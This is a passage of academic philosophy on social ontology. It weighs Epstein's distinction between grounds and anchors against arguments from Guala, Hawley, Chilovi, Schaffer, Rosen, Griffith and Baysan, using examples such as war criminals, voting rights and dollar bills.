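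Guala thinks that once we separate these levels, one account is enough for each. Something is money because it performs certain functions, and causal links between those functions hold the type together. For instance, a currency that loses its value quickly can't be a good medium of exchange, because trade takes time. Something is a dollar because it meets a conventional condition, such as having been issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing. This condition stays in place because it helps people predict each other's behaviour and coordinate. If people could no longer infer that others would accept a bill from the fact that the Bureau printed it, the condition would stop influencing what they do.

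Epstein denies that he has confused anything. He considers the bill in his wallet a token of many types, including *dollar* and *money*. On Guala's usage, the bill would instead be part of a single object made up of all dollars. The letter "a", a textbook example of a type, would no longer count as one, because it too has a history. Epstein sees no reason why types can't have historical conditions, since they can have conditions about shape.

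This answers the charge of confusion, but not the charge that pluralism is unsupported. Epstein agrees that he didn't argue for it in the book. Guala could also keep his two levels by speaking of kinds defined by a role and more specific kinds that fill it, instead of types and tokens. Epstein suggests this himself and accepts that it fits some kinds. Driving on the left and driving on the right, for example, may be two solutions to one coordination problem. But he thinks it doesn't fit most kinds, such as marriage. Guala holds that marriage everywhere solves a problem to do with procreation, education, economic cooperation and emotional support. Epstein replies that nobody has managed to say exactly what this problem is, because there isn't just one. Some cultures share certain problems that marriage solves, other cultures share different ones, and some problems are purely local.

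Guala's better defence may be that prediction is useful everywhere. People use the label "war criminal" to condemn and deter, but he points out that it also supports predictions. If it stuck to Mladić, we could predict that he would probably not visit New York or run for president. This seems to explain why people keep a kind, but not why it has its particular conditions. Marriage laws would be equally predictable in a country that set the minimum age at 18 and in one that set it at 21. To find out why the age is 18 in the first country, we would still have to look at its statutes, court decisions and customs.

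## Telling grounds from anchors by changing the practices

The main test of whether a practice behind a social fact is a ground or an anchor is to take away the practice, keep people's conduct the same, and ask whether the fact still obtains. If it does, and nothing else has taken the practice's place, the practice was not one of the grounds.

This is harder to apply than it sounds. Billy would not have been a dollar if the Bureau of Engraving and Printing hadn't printed it. But as Hawley points out, it seems just as true that Billy would not have been a dollar if Americans had never accepted that the Bureau's bills are dollars. So their acceptance seems to be a ground too.

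Epstein can accept both judgements because he thinks there are two ways to imagine a world with different practices. We can ask what would have been a dollar if Americans had accepted a different rule. Or we can keep the actual rule and ask whether a bill would meet that rule's conditions in a world where nobody had accepted it. He thinks we have to keep the actual rule to find the grounds.

### The world that ends in 1500

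Epstein holds that Genghis Khan was a war criminal for ordering the slaughter of the people of Nishapur, a city in Persia, in 1221, even though the Geneva Conventions now in force date from 1949. His reason is that the facts that anchor the kind *war criminal* make it apply to the past as well as the future. The kind also applies in places that had no part in setting it up, so citizens of a country that had signed no treaty like the Geneva Conventions could be war criminals too.

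These cases don't yet show that the Conventions aren't grounds, since a fact can have grounds in other places and at other times. So Epstein imagines a world that is just like ours except that it ends in 1500. Khan orders the same slaughter there, but nobody ever drafts a convention or sets up a tribunal. Epstein judges that Khan is a war criminal in that world too. He then imagines a similar world in which Khan has a brother, Chuck, who commits similar atrocities, and he says that Chuck is also a war criminal. Since Chuck doesn't exist in our world, we can't just be repeating a judgement we have already made about a real person.

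The general thesis behind these verdicts is *universality*. Suppose that certain facts in the actual world, A1 to An, anchor the conditions for belonging to a social kind K. Epstein's thesis is then:

> The fact that x is a K can obtain in other possible worlds even if A1 to An do not obtain there.

He adds that those worlds must have no substitute anchors either. Otherwise, a world in which the same nations signed the same treaty in Lausanne would count as an example of universality, even though it would show only that the treaty didn't have to be signed in Geneva.

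Universality is the thesis that the conditions for membership in a kind don't include the existence of the anchors. A kind can still have no members in some worlds. For example, a world where nobody ever harms anyone has no war criminals, because nobody there meets the conditions.

### Four worlds and two sets of standards

We can see what Epstein's verdict depends on by varying the massacre and the Conventions separately. In two of the following worlds, Khan spares Nishapur and commits no other atrocities. In every world, any conventions have the same content as ours.

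| World | Massacre? | Conventions? | Is Khan a war criminal by our standards? | Is he one by that world's own standards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Khan is violent, and the world ends in 1500 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Khan is peaceful, and history goes on | No | Yes | No | No |
| Khan is peaceful, and the world ends in 1500 | No | No | No | No |

If we remove the massacre from our world, Khan is no longer a war criminal by our standards or by those of the altered world, so the massacre is a ground on both readings. If we remove the Conventions instead, he stops being a war criminal by the altered world's standards but remains one by ours.

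Epstein describes such verdicts by distinguishing two contexts. The *context of obtaining* is the one in which we ask whether someone is a war criminal, and the *context of anchoring* is the one whose facts set up what it takes to be a war criminal. Each row of the table is a different context of obtaining. The context of anchoring is our world in every row if we judge by our own standards, but it is the world in that row if we judge by local standards. In the worlds that end in 1500, nothing sets up the kind, so by local standards nobody is a war criminal.

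To test for grounds, we should change the context of obtaining and keep the context of anchoring fixed. If we let both change, we will count every anchor as a ground, because removing the anchors removes the kind. We let both change when we said that Billy would not have been a dollar if Americans had accepted a different rule.

Local standards can also exist but conflict with ours. If medieval rulers had signed a treaty that let a besieger kill everyone in a city that had refused to surrender, Khan could be a war criminal by our standards but not by theirs. On Epstein's account, their treaty sets up a different kind from the one our standards set up, and we can ask who would belong to either kind in any world.

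Contexts can be times or places as well as worlds. If we judged Khan by the standards of the thirteenth century, when there were no Conventions, the entry for our world's own standards would be "no".

### Describing a society in its own categories or in ours

Anthropologists have a similar distinction. An *emic* description of a culture uses the culture's own categories, and an *etic* one uses categories from elsewhere, such as the anthropologist's own. Epstein's example of an emic question is whether there are baristas in Italy, and his example of an etic one is whether there were baristas in ancient Egypt. The conditions for being a barista are the same in both cases. If there were none in Egypt, it is because nobody there did what baristas do, not because the Egyptians lacked the category.

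Epstein thinks etic description is possible because a kind can have members in places where its anchors are missing. Social scientists do describe societies this way. Economic historians, for example, estimate the gross domestic product of the Roman Empire, though no Roman measured it.

But historians often refuse to apply later categories to the past, as Hawley points out. Some historians of science insist on "actors' categories", meaning concepts that the people they study could have used. She argues that in some contexts it makes sense to ask whether the emperor Caligula was a war criminal only if we mean whether he broke whatever laws governed warfare in his own time. Many historians regard applying later categories as anachronistic and useless for explaining what happened.

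A description can be true without explaining anything, though. Khan could not have been defying a treaty that nobody had yet written, so the Conventions don't help to explain why he gave the order, but he could still have met their conditions.

In Hawley's other example, which does not depend on what historians find useful, humanity has died out. She says it then makes perfect sense to say that Billy is no longer a dollar. It is still true that the Bureau printed Billy, but nobody is left to accept the rule. If this is right, removing the anchors can stop something from belonging to a social kind even when nothing about its origin has changed.

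What the example shows depends on the conditions for being a dollar. If a dollar has to be usable as money, human extinction removes a ground as well as an anchor. If it only has to come from the Bureau, perhaps Billy remains a dollar that nobody can spend. A denarius in a museum is still a denarius, although the Roman state is gone. We may be inclined to agree with Hawley because we are thinking about *money* rather than *dollars*. We can't apply the test until we have a reasonably good list of the conditions.

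Hawley concludes that when we talk about other times, we can either hold our present anchors fixed or use the anchors of the time we are talking about. She doesn't think this prevents anchors from being a kind of ground. Epstein replies that he allows both readings, but that only the first can settle their dispute. Everyone agrees that Khan is not a war criminal by the standards of a world with no laws of war. But someone who thinks that anchors are always among the grounds has to explain how he could be a war criminal in that world by *our* standards, and Epstein thinks they can't do this without changing the usual account of grounding or of social facts.

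### Chilovi's argument from time

Epstein's examples suggest two arguments, one about times and one about worlds. Chilovi (2025), in *The Metaphysics of Legal Facts*, sets out a version of each with explicit premises. Both versions are about legal facts, such as the fact that someone has the right to vote, and *legal norms*, rules that connect a legal property with the conditions for having it. Their conclusion is that some legal facts do not have such norms among their grounds. Epstein's conclusion is slightly different because it is about the enactments and customs that set up the norms.

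The argument from time is:

1. *Temporal Dissonance*: at some time, a legal fact obtains although no norm for that legal property exists at that time.
2. *Synchronicity*: facts can ground another fact only if they all obtain at the same time as it does.
3. Therefore, some legal fact does not have any norm for that legal property among its grounds.

If Khan was already a war criminal in 1221, he is the obvious example of Temporal Dissonance. Someone who believes in natural law could deny that he is an example by arguing that the laws of war existed before anyone wrote them down. But Chilovi points out that the argument needs only one example, and presumably nobody thinks that every legal norm has always existed.

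Another reply is that "war criminal" has two senses. In the ordinary sense, a war criminal is someone who commits certain atrocities in a war. In the legal sense, it is someone who meets the conditions in the Conventions, so nobody could be one before the Conventions existed. On this reply, Khan was a war criminal in 1221 only in the ordinary sense, and that is not a legal fact. Chilovi thinks this may be right about Khan but doubts that it would deal with every case, because some laws do apply to the past.

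Suppose a parliament passes a law in June that taxes every sale since January. On what Chilovi calls the *static* view of retroactive laws, a sale made in February was already taxable in February, though nobody could have known this at the time. On the *dynamic* view, it became taxable in June. If the Conventions apply to the past, the static view implies that Khan's actions were already war crimes in 1221. On the dynamic view, it became true only in 1949 that they had been war crimes.

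Only the static view supports Temporal Dissonance. Chilovi suggests that the dynamic view may be closer to our ordinary idea of retroactivity, but worries that it makes the past change. This kind of change may not be a serious problem. The war of 1914 to 1918 became the first of two world wars when another broke out in 1939, and this did not alter anything that had happened in the trenches. However, someone who prefers the static view can say that the war was the first of two all along.

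It is also unclear whether the laws of war are retroactive. Chilovi only assumes that they are for the sake of argument. The International Criminal Court can't try anyone for acts committed before its statute came into force in 2002, but someone it can't try for that reason may still be a war criminal.

Synchronicity is the much weaker premise. A promise you made last week can help ground your obligation today, and a ceremony long ago can ground the fact that a name refers to someone. Chilovi reports a growing consensus that grounds need not be simultaneous with what they ground. In these examples the grounds come first, whereas the Conventions came more than seven centuries after the massacre. But some grounds may also come later than what they ground. If we ought to do whatever will have the best consequences, what we ought to do now depends partly on the future.

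Legal facts can also outlast norms. In another of Chilovi's examples, Mary buys an estate under a law that allows her to, and the legislature later repeals the law. She still owns the estate. People who accept grounds from the past can say that the repealed law partly grounds her owning it today. Someone might reply that another norm is still in force, namely that people keep what they lawfully acquired until they give it up. If so, Mary's estate isn't an example of Temporal Dissonance.

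Epstein doesn't need Synchronicity and rejects it, as his footprint example shows, so his case for separating anchors from grounds depends on other possible worlds.

### Chilovi's argument from possible worlds

Chilovi's second argument replaces times with worlds:

1. *Modal Dissonance*: in some possible world, a legal fact obtains although no norm for that legal property exists in that world.
2. *Worldbound*: facts can ground another fact only if they all obtain in the same world as it does.
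3. Therefore, some legal fact does not have any norm for that legal property among its grounds.

Modal Dissonance is close to universality, but it is about norms instead of anchors. The distinction between the ordinary and legal senses of "war criminal" is a more serious objection to it than to Temporal Dissonance. In the world that ends in 1500, Khan would be a war criminal in the ordinary sense but not in the legal one. Chilovi could answer the same objection about time by pointing to retroactive laws, but sees no obvious equivalent for possible worlds. Legislators don't say whether a law covers worlds without legislators. Chilovi concludes that anyone who uses the argument should supply convincing examples.

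Epstein's evidence is that we often apply social kinds to situations that never happened. We might ask whether Hitler would have been a war criminal if he had been raised differently, or how different incentives could have reduced war crimes in Syria. But anyone asking these questions would normally leave the laws of war in place, so the examples don't show that we apply the kind to situations without the anchors.

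Another of Epstein's examples does remove the anchors. He imagines a colony of pigs in a world that has never had people, and says the pigs are unkosher. This seems right to the extent that nothing more would have to happen to the pigs to make them unkosher. But someone who disagrees could say they only have the features that *would* make them unkosher if there were a Jewish community.

One can also deny Modal Dissonance by giving a different account of norms. Perhaps norms are abstract objects that people create, as some philosophers think fictional characters are. An abstract object has no location, so once people have created a norm, perhaps it exists relative to every time and every world. Chilovi finds this view elusive. Even if it works, it doesn't help someone who thinks the signing of the Conventions is among the grounds, since the signing happened in 1949 and the other world ended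 in 1500.

Worldbound extends to every possible world the idea that grounding is factive, but it may have exceptions. Talking donkeys are possible, and one might think this is because some possible world contains them. The fact that they are possible would then obtain in our world because of a fact in another. This example is controversial, since some philosophers hold that the natures of things, not other worlds, ground facts about what is possible.

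Even if the example works, we could still say that Worldbound holds for *non-modal* facts, which concern only the world in which they obtain. Chilovi considers this restriction and notes that the example would then refute Worldbound only if Khan's being a war criminal is a non-modal fact. It seems to be one, because it seems to concern only Khan and what he did. But Schaffer denies this because he thinks social properties are really relations to rules, which may belong to another world.

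### Kinds that apply less widely

Universality is much less plausible for some legal properties than for *war criminal*. Chilovi gives the example of Esther, an eighteen-year-old American citizen who has the right to vote. If the right to vote is universal, she also has it in a world where American law sets the voting age at 21, because she still meets the conditions that our laws set up. It is hard to believe that she would have the right to vote in that world.

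A defender of universality can reply that we have to choose a context of anchoring before we ask the question. Esther has the right to vote in that world by the standards of our laws, but not by the standards of its own. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the local reading is so much more natural for voting rights than for war crimes.

Some kinds may apply more widely than others. Chilovi mentions this option, which would require us to look at each norm separately. Epstein already accepts something similar about the times at which kinds apply. He says the anchors of *insider trader* were set in 1934 to apply only from then on, so someone who traded on inside information in 1933 was not an insider trader, but someone who did so in 1935 was.

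The conditions for having a legal property can also mention the law itself. If people have the right to vote only when the law in force where they live gives it to them, then the enactment of that law is a ground of their having the right. Taking away the enactment would change whether they have the right, even with the context of anchoring held fixed. The test would correctly show that the enactment is a ground, but the enactment may also be an anchor, and the test would not rule that out.

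We also can't conclude that something is an anchor just because the social fact would survive without it. In 1859 the businessman Henri Dunant saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino, and his account of it helped bring about the first Geneva Convention. By our standards, Khan is still a war criminal in a world where Dunant was never born. But Dunant's visit is a cause of the laws of war, not an anchor. To find the anchors, we also have to vary the context of anchoring and ask which changes to it would give us different conditions.

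Even if Epstein is right about every case, it may not follow that anchoring is a different relation from grounding. Raven (2024), in *Etic Theorizing Unanchored*, grants for the sake of argument that Khan is a war criminal in a world without the Conventions. He points out that the enactment of the Conventions and the rules it set up both belong to our world. So the enactment could ground the rules without any grounding across worlds.

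Raven borrows a distinction between being true *in* a world and being true *at* it to explain how those rules could hold where nobody set them up. If Socrates was never born in some world, we can truly say of that world, from outside, that Socrates does not exist. On some views, nobody in that world could say this, because there is no Socrates there to talk about. The claim is then true at that world but not in it. Similarly, the rules for being a war criminal might hold at the world that ends in 1500, though nobody there could state them.

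On this proposal, Khan's order still helps to ground his being a war criminal, and both facts obtain in his own world. So whether the Conventions are among the grounds of that fact is a separate question from whether their enactment grounds the rules. Removing the Conventions bears on the first question, but it doesn't show how they relate to the rules. Raven admits that the proposal is only a sketch of how rules could apply where nobody set them up. He also doubts that the people who wrote the Conventions consciously intended to make their rules hold necessarily, which is what universality seems to require.

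## Deciding whether anchors are themselves grounds

*Conjunctivism* is Epstein's name for the view that the anchors of a social fact are among its grounds. According to a conjunctivist, Billy is a dollar because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing printed it and also because Americans accept that the Bureau's bills are dollars. She can agree that the printing and the acceptance play different roles, but she denies that we need two relations, grounding and anchoring, to describe them.

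On the version Hawley defends, people's acceptance grounds the frame principle, which helps to ground the fact that Billy is a dollar. If grounding is transitive, the acceptance also partially grounds that fact. But Hawley points out that someone could think acceptance grounds the frame principle without thinking the frame principle grounds anything about Billy. This person, whose view resembles Raven's proposal, would reject conjunctivism but still not need a separate relation of anchoring. So Epstein has to do more than refute conjunctivism to show that anchoring is a separate relation.

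Epstein therefore adds that the two relations connect different things. Grounding connects some facts to another fact, whereas anchors set up a way of grounding facts of a certain sort. This argument is not decisive, because it also seems to be a fact that the Bureau's printing a bill grounds its being a dollar, and metaphysicians ask what grounds facts like that.

### The argument from the voting age

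The best short argument for conjunctivism is about Esther, the eighteen-year-old American citizen who has the right to vote. Chilovi gives it for laws, and we can set it out as follows:

1. Suppose that Esther's age and citizenship fully ground her right to vote.
2. Full grounds necessitate what they ground.
3. So Esther has the right to vote in every possible world where she is an eighteen-year-old American citizen.
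4. But in some possible worlds American law sets the voting age at 21, and eighteen-year-old Esther does not have the right to vote there.

Most American states set the voting age at 21 until 1971, so step 4 is plausible. Because steps 3 and 4 conflict, Esther's age and citizenship must be only partial grounds. The obvious ground to add is the law, since Esther has the right to vote in every world where she is an eighteen-year-old citizen and the law gives such citizens the vote.

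Chilovi also mentions that lawyers work out people's rights from the facts of the case together with the law, which suggests that both help to explain those rights. This is weaker evidence, because a fact can help us work something out without helping to explain it. To work out who held a gun, a detective may need to know that no two people share fingerprints, but that fact isn't part of what made it the case that the suspect held it.

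Opponents of the argument can deny that full grounds necessitate what they ground. They might say that Esther's age and citizenship fully ground her right to vote even though they necessitate it only in the worlds to which the law applies. But then the presence of the full grounds in a world without the Geneva Conventions would no longer be enough to show that Khan is a war criminal there, and Epstein would have to rely on our judgement about the case. Alternatively, opponents can keep necessitation and say that, by our standards, Esther has the right to vote even in the world where the voting age is 21. Chilovi reads Epstein this way, whereas Griffith (2017), in *Social Construction and Grounding*, reads *The Ant Trap* as denying that the grounds of social facts necessitate them.

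Even if the argument succeeds, it may not extend to other social facts. Epstein can agree that the law is among the grounds of Esther's right if the conditions for having the right mention the law in force. To reach the same conclusion about war criminals, the conjunctivist would need a world where someone commits the same atrocities in a war but is not a war criminal. Epstein denies that the world that ends in 1500 is such a world.

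### The regress argument

Epstein has another argument against conjunctivism, which is about what people accept when they set up a kind. Suppose Searle is right that collective acceptance anchors the conditions for being a dollar. On Epstein's account, people accept this rule:

> The fact that the Bureau printed a bill fully grounds the fact that it is a dollar.

If conjunctivism is true, people's acceptance of the rule is also one of the grounds. The printing is then not a full ground, and the rule that people accept is false. So the conjunctivist seems committed to saying that people create dollars by accepting something false about them.

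She could try to correct the rule by adding the missing ground. People would then accept that a bill is a dollar in virtue of two facts, that the Bureau printed it and that people accept the original rule. But they now accept the corrected rule, not the original, so their acceptance of the *corrected* rule must be among the grounds. Adding this produces a third rule with the same fault, and so on without end. Hawley agrees that this is hopeless and adds that it is psychologically implausible that people accept anything so complicated.

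A rule that refers to itself would stop the regress. For example, people might accept that a bill is a dollar in virtue of the fact that the Bureau printed it and the fact that they accept *this very rule*. Chilovi reports that Louis deRosset has developed a proposal of this kind for laws, and that others doubt it can work. Self-reference is more plausible in statutes, which often describe people as entitled to something "under this Act", than in the attitudes of people who use money.

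A rule is supposed to settle what it takes to be a dollar. If people accept only that the printing is a *partial* ground, what they accept would be true under conjunctivism, but someone who knew only that would not know what else to look for.

The conjunctivist might also accept that the rule is false. Chilovi notes that laws can have false content, as in legal fictions. A law might treat an adopted child as having been born to her adoptive parents, and this can give her a right to inherit even though everyone knows she wasn't born to them. But it would be surprising if every social kind rested on a fiction, including kinds whose members nobody has any reason to misdescribe.

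### Rosen's problem about the form of laws

Hawley's own reply is that people accept only the plain conditional that if the Bureau printed a bill, it is a dollar. Conjunctivists can agree that this conditional is true, so no regress starts. However, Gideon Rosen has raised a problem about the logical form of laws that also affects Hawley's reply. Chilovi explains the problem in detail.

Suppose the voting law is just the generalization that every adult citizen has the right to vote. Generalizations seem to hold because of their instances. If everyone in a class passed an exam, for example, this is because Ann passed, Ben passed, and so on. The voting law's instance for Esther is that if she is an adult citizen, she has the right to vote. This conditional holds at least partly because she does have the right to vote, so her right helps to ground the law. If the law also helps to ground Esther's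 right, then by transitivity her right helps to ground itself, which most philosophers think is impossible.

Hawley's view risks the same circularity. If the conditional about the Bureau's bills holds partly because Billy is a dollar, it can't also be part of what makes Billy a dollar.

The natural solution is to say that the ground is the fact that *according to American law* every adult citizen has the right to vote, rather than the generalization itself. This fact isn't grounded in its instances. Rosen remarks that nobody thinks it is illegal to drive down Main Street at 80 mph because particular acts of speeding there happen to be illegal. Hawley could similarly say that people's acceptance of the conditional, rather than the conditional itself, helps to make Billy a dollar.

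But if American law gives every adult citizen the right to vote, it seems to follow that it gives every *wealthy* adult citizen that right too. Suppose Esther is a wealthy adult citizen. We could then combine this second "law" with her age, citizenship and wealth, and conclude that she has the right to vote partly in virtue of being rich. That is absurd, so something must distinguish the real law from the bogus one, even though they have the same form.

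One could say that some of what follows from the law isn't itself law. Chilovi thinks this may be too drastic, because wealthy citizens do have the right to vote under American law. The parallel claim about acceptance is less drastic, since people don't accept everything that follows from what they accept. But anyone who accepts that the Bureau's bills are dollars would surely accept, if asked, that its coffee-stained bills are dollars. So Hawley would still have to explain why the stain isn't part of what grounds the fact that a stained bill is a dollar.

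Rosen's solution is that laws contain an explanation. According to American law, adult citizens have the right to vote *because* they are adult citizens. It doesn't follow that wealthy adult citizens have the right because they are wealthy adult citizens, so Rosen avoids the bogus law. But if "because" means full grounding, the conjunctivist faces Epstein's argument again, since the law would be false if it were one of the grounds. If it means partial grounding, the law seems to leave out some of what it takes to have the right.

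Rosen considers a generic sense of explanation that covers causes, grounds and anything else that explains, but it isn't clear that these have anything interesting in common. David Enoch suggests a special relation of *legal grounding*. In this sense, Esther's age and citizenship fully explain her right within the framework of the law, while a full explanation from outside the framework also includes the law. Critics worry that we would then also need a relation of chess grounding, by which checkmate makes someone the winner, and another for spelling mistakes. We could avoid this by defining legal grounding as ordinary grounding with the help of a law, but the definition is circular if the content of a law is about legal grounding.

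So Hawley's plain conditional stops the regress, but the most natural way to exclude irrelevant grounds puts a "because" back into the rule. This makes the regress argument harder to escape than it first seems, though it doesn't refute conjunctivism.

### Schaffer's relations reply

A conjunctivist also has to address the Khan case. In *Anchoring as Grounding*, Schaffer (2019) accepts that someone can be a war criminal in a world without the anchors, yet still counts the anchors as grounds. He offers two ways to combine these claims. One appeals to the definition of the term "war criminal", and the other, which he calls the *relations reply*, concerns what it is to be a war criminal.

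As Epstein presents it, the relations reply is that being a war criminal is a relation between a person and a rule. "Mladić is a war criminal" is therefore short for something like "Mladić is a war criminal relative to our present rule about war crimes". Schaffer thinks all social properties are relational in this way.

He compares them to the property of being taller than Schaffer. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, died in 1940, but he had this property partly because of how tall Schaffer is now. Hagrid, the half-giant in the Harry Potter books, has it partly because of how tall Schaffer is in the actual world. If a relation can connect things in different times and worlds, its grounds can be in different times and worlds too. So what Khan did in the world that ends in 1500, together with a rule that exists here, can make him a war criminal there.

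The reply also works for the world where the voting age is 21, since Esther can have the right to vote there relative to our law but lack it relative to the local law. Chilovi adds that she couldn't exercise the right she has relative to our law, because nobody at the polling station there would apply that law.

Epstein has three objections. One is that grounding is factive, meaning that only facts that obtain in a world can ground anything there, and nobody enacted our rule in the world that ends in 1500. He doesn't rest his case on this objection, because he would rather avoid the controversy over how to ground modal facts, which concern more than one world. He is willing to grant that such facts might have grounds in other worlds, but he denies that Khan's being a war criminal is a modal fact.

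This leads to Epstein's objection about hidden relata, the unmentioned things that a relation is supposed to connect. Being a lamp does not seem to be a relation to a standard for lamps. It may depend on an object's history, since perhaps only things made to give light are lamps. But when we look for lamps in other places and times, we look for things with the right structure and history, and we keep our standards fixed. If our practices had been different, we might have set up a different property, which Epstein calls being a "shlamp", but we are not looking for shlamps.

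Epstein also doubts that simple words ever express relations between worlds. Suppose Alice exists in another possible world but not in ours. Saying that Alice is taller than Schaffer could mean that she would be taller than him if she existed here, that he would be shorter than her if he existed there, or that her height there is greater than his height here. We normally need a longer phrase to specify which comparison we mean. Hagrid is an even less helpful example, because philosophers disagree about what fictional characters are.

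This objection is stronger for some social properties than for others. We often leave a relatum unmentioned, as when we say that it is noon without naming a time zone. Legal properties seem similar. Whether it is legal to turn right at a red light depends on the jurisdiction, and Chilovi observes that law is always the law of some system. So the claim that Esther's right to vote is a relation to American law is fairly plausible. The claim that being a lamp or a peasant is a relation to a rule is less plausible, but Schaffer needs all social properties to be relational in this way.

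Epstein also objects that Schaffer has no principled way to say which rule applies. When we ask whether there are war criminals in some other society, the rule might be ours, or that society's if it has one, or perhaps a neighbour's. Epstein calls this "jumpy shiftiness" and says that real social properties don't shift in this way, because the conditions for being a war criminal are the same whichever society we ask about.

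But Epstein faces a similar question. He thinks we can judge Khan by our standards or by local ones, and his theory doesn't determine which to use in a given conversation. The two philosophers differ in how they describe the choice, since for Epstein changing the anchors gives us a different property, whereas for Schaffer it gives us the same relation to a different rule. Schaffer could say that the speaker's purposes settle which rule is relevant, as they settle which time zone is relevant when someone says it is noon. The objection about hidden relata seems more serious.

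### Five places for a rule in an explanation

So far the choice has been whether to count the rule as a ground of a social fact. Chilovi distinguishes more options, each giving laws a different place in the explanation of legal facts. Some of them concern the fact that Esther's age and citizenship ground her right to vote, which we can call the *link*.

| What the voting law does | Her age and citizenship are | Main difficulties |
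|---|---|---|
| Helps to ground Esther's right | Partial grounds | Finding a form for laws that avoids Rosen's problems |
| Helps to ground both her right and the link | Partial grounds | Rosen's problems, and a conflict with the main theories of what grounds links |
| Helps to ground the link only | A full ground | The same conflict, and the argument from the voting age |
| Connects the grounds to her right, as a linking principle | A full ground | The argument from the voting age, and laws seem too local and changeable to be such principles |
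| Nothing, because it only summarizes what grounds what | A full ground | The argument from the voting age, and the law does seem to explain her right |

The first option amounts to conjunctivism if we add that enactments and customs ground the law. The second also addresses why age matters to voting and wealth doesn't. It is natural to cite the law here, so perhaps the law grounds the link as well as the right. But the law can be only a partial ground of the link, because the same law could exist if Esther had been born abroad and never become a citizen, and then her citizenship would not ground anything.

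The third option keeps this answer and drops the claim that the law grounds the right itself. This avoids the regress, because age and citizenship can then be a full ground of the right, as the law states. But metaphysicians have theories about what grounds a grounding link, and none of these theories includes statutes among those grounds. Some metaphysicians hold that the grounds themselves ground the link, so that Esther's age and citizenship would ground both her right and the fact that they ground it. Others add the natures of the things involved, and others hold that links obtain in virtue of nothing. A defender of the third option could reply that these theories have to fit laws as well as the examples metaphysicians usually discuss, such as sets and their members.

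On the fourth option, an explanation has three parts. When a stone breaks a window, for example, the parts are the impact, the breaking, and a law of nature that connects the two events without being another cause. Similarly, a rule of inference links the premises of an argument to its conclusion but is not another premise. On this view, the voting law helps to explain Esther's right but is not another ground for it.

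But philosophers usually take the principles that connect grounds to what they ground to be necessary and very general. For example, one principle covers all sets, including the set containing Socrates and the set containing Plato. Voting laws, however, vary between countries, and legislators can repeal them. Perhaps a single principle covers all these laws, namely that whenever a law attaches a right to certain conditions, the law and a person's meeting those conditions together ground that person's having the right. But then the law is a partial ground, as on the first option.

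Chilovi places Epstein's theory under the fifth option. The frame principle for voting describes how facts about age and citizenship ground facts about the right to vote, but it doesn't make them do so. We still need it to work out who has the right. Some followers of Hume think of laws of nature in a similar way, as only summaries of what happens. But a summary of what happens in nature is true because of its instances, whereas on Epstein's view the frame principle is true because of enactments, court decisions and customs.

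This also matters for the complaint that the fifth option leaves the law with nothing to explain. On this option, the rule explains nothing, but the enactment that set it up does. Epstein insists that anchors are part of the metaphysical explanation of social facts. His argument against Schaffer depends on this, because we need a second relation only if anchors explain something about Khan's being a war criminal.

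Chilovi also considers a view without rules, on which statutes and court decisions help to ground Esther's right with no law in between. This view avoids Rosen's problem because it has no law that needs a logical form. But its defenders have to explain how an enactment makes age matter and wealth irrelevant without producing a rule to that effect.

Chilovi concludes that every option has problems. The last three all face the argument from the voting age, which is much less troubling for *war criminal* than for the right to vote. The first two require an account of what laws are like, whichever social kind is in question. So there may not be one answer for all social facts. Perhaps the law is a partial ground when having a status depends on the law in force, but not when the status applies to people who never lived under that law.

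### Whether social ontology needs either relation

Mikkola's doubts are broader. She thinks grounding is a poor tool for understanding society, and Epstein reports that she also doubts that anchoring has any interesting philosophical use. Griffith discusses several of Mikkola's reasons.

One objection is that tracing grounds leads to fundamental facts, and nobody learns anything about money or gender from facts about particles. Griffith replies that we can stop before we get that far. Someone who wants to know what makes people members of an oppressed group can look for the social arrangements that ground their membership, and try to change those arrangements, without asking what grounds them.

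Mikkola also argues that social facts can depend on each other in both directions, which grounding doesn't allow. For example, certain pieces of paper are money because people accept them as money, and people accept them as money because they are money. Griffith thinks "because" has two meanings here. People's acceptance makes the paper money, and recognizing that it is money then causes them to keep accepting it. This seems right, since the second "because" explains how people come by their attitudes.

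Griffith's remaining worry is that grounds are supposed to necessitate what they ground, while social facts seem to depend on contingent circumstances. She says we could include the whole social context among the grounds, but that might bring in much that is irrelevant to the fact. Another option is to compare the context to oxygen, which makes it possible for a struck match to light but isn't what sets it off. Griffith mentions Epstein's anchors as a further option, so the choice between anchors and grounds is partly a choice about how to deal with context.

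Griffith's own proposal is about *social construction*, the idea that people's practices make some things what they are. On his account, someone is socially constructed as a member of a kind, in the non-causal sense, if and only if particular features of social reality at least partly ground their being a member. This clarifies the disagreement over whether gender is socially constructed. A traditionalist thinks a woman's anatomy fully grounds her being a woman, while a constructionist thinks it is at most a partial ground and that the full grounds include her position in society.

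If anchors are not grounds, however, a definition like this one is too narrow when we extend it beyond people. On Epstein's view, the fact that a sandwich contains ham fully grounds its being unkosher, and that fact is not social. Yet *unkosher* is a good example of a category that people constructed. Griffith says in a note that those who accept Epstein's distinction could count a fact as socially constructed if it has either social grounds or social anchors, though a conjunctivist doesn't need to add the clause about anchors.

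Baysan (2024), in *Social constructs and how not to ground them*, argues that talk of grounding adds nothing to what constructionists have already taught us about race and gender. His main target is Schaffer's claim that to be socially constructed is to have "distinctive social patterns" among one's grounds. Schaffer includes "distinctive" to exclude cases like the set whose only member is American society. American society grounds the set's existence, but nobody would call the set a social construct in the usual sense. Baysan replies that the explanation then depends entirely on the word "distinctive", and that we don't know what makes something a social construct until someone tells us what is distinctive about the patterns, or about how they ground it.

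This is a good objection to a definition of social construction, but not to using grounding to describe particular constructs. Baysan himself agrees that whatever grounds something also explains it. A historian who says which practices ground someone's being a serf has told us something about why that person is a serf, even if we can't yet say what social construction is in general.

Baysan also points out that people often construct social kinds out of things that aren't social, such as gender out of biological sex, and race out of skin colour and ancestry. He concludes that we have to say what a construct is made from, as well as how it relates to a social pattern. Epstein's distinction seems suited to this, because it lets non-social facts be grounds while social facts are anchors. But a conjunctivist can also treat both as grounds with different roles, so Baysan's point supports distinguishing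 the roles but doesn't show that there are two relations.

Baysan's most radical suggestion is that some social constructs may not be derivative in the way that grounded things are supposed to be. The philosopher Ian Hacking described how classifying people changes their behaviour, which then changes the classification. Baysan thinks that if gender can influence the people whose behaviour produced it, it may be something over and above that behaviour. But this kind of influence takes time, so people's behaviour this year could ground this year's facts about gender, and those facts could cause people to behave differently next year. We would need a further reason to think that social kinds have powers that don't come from their grounds.

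### What depends on the answer

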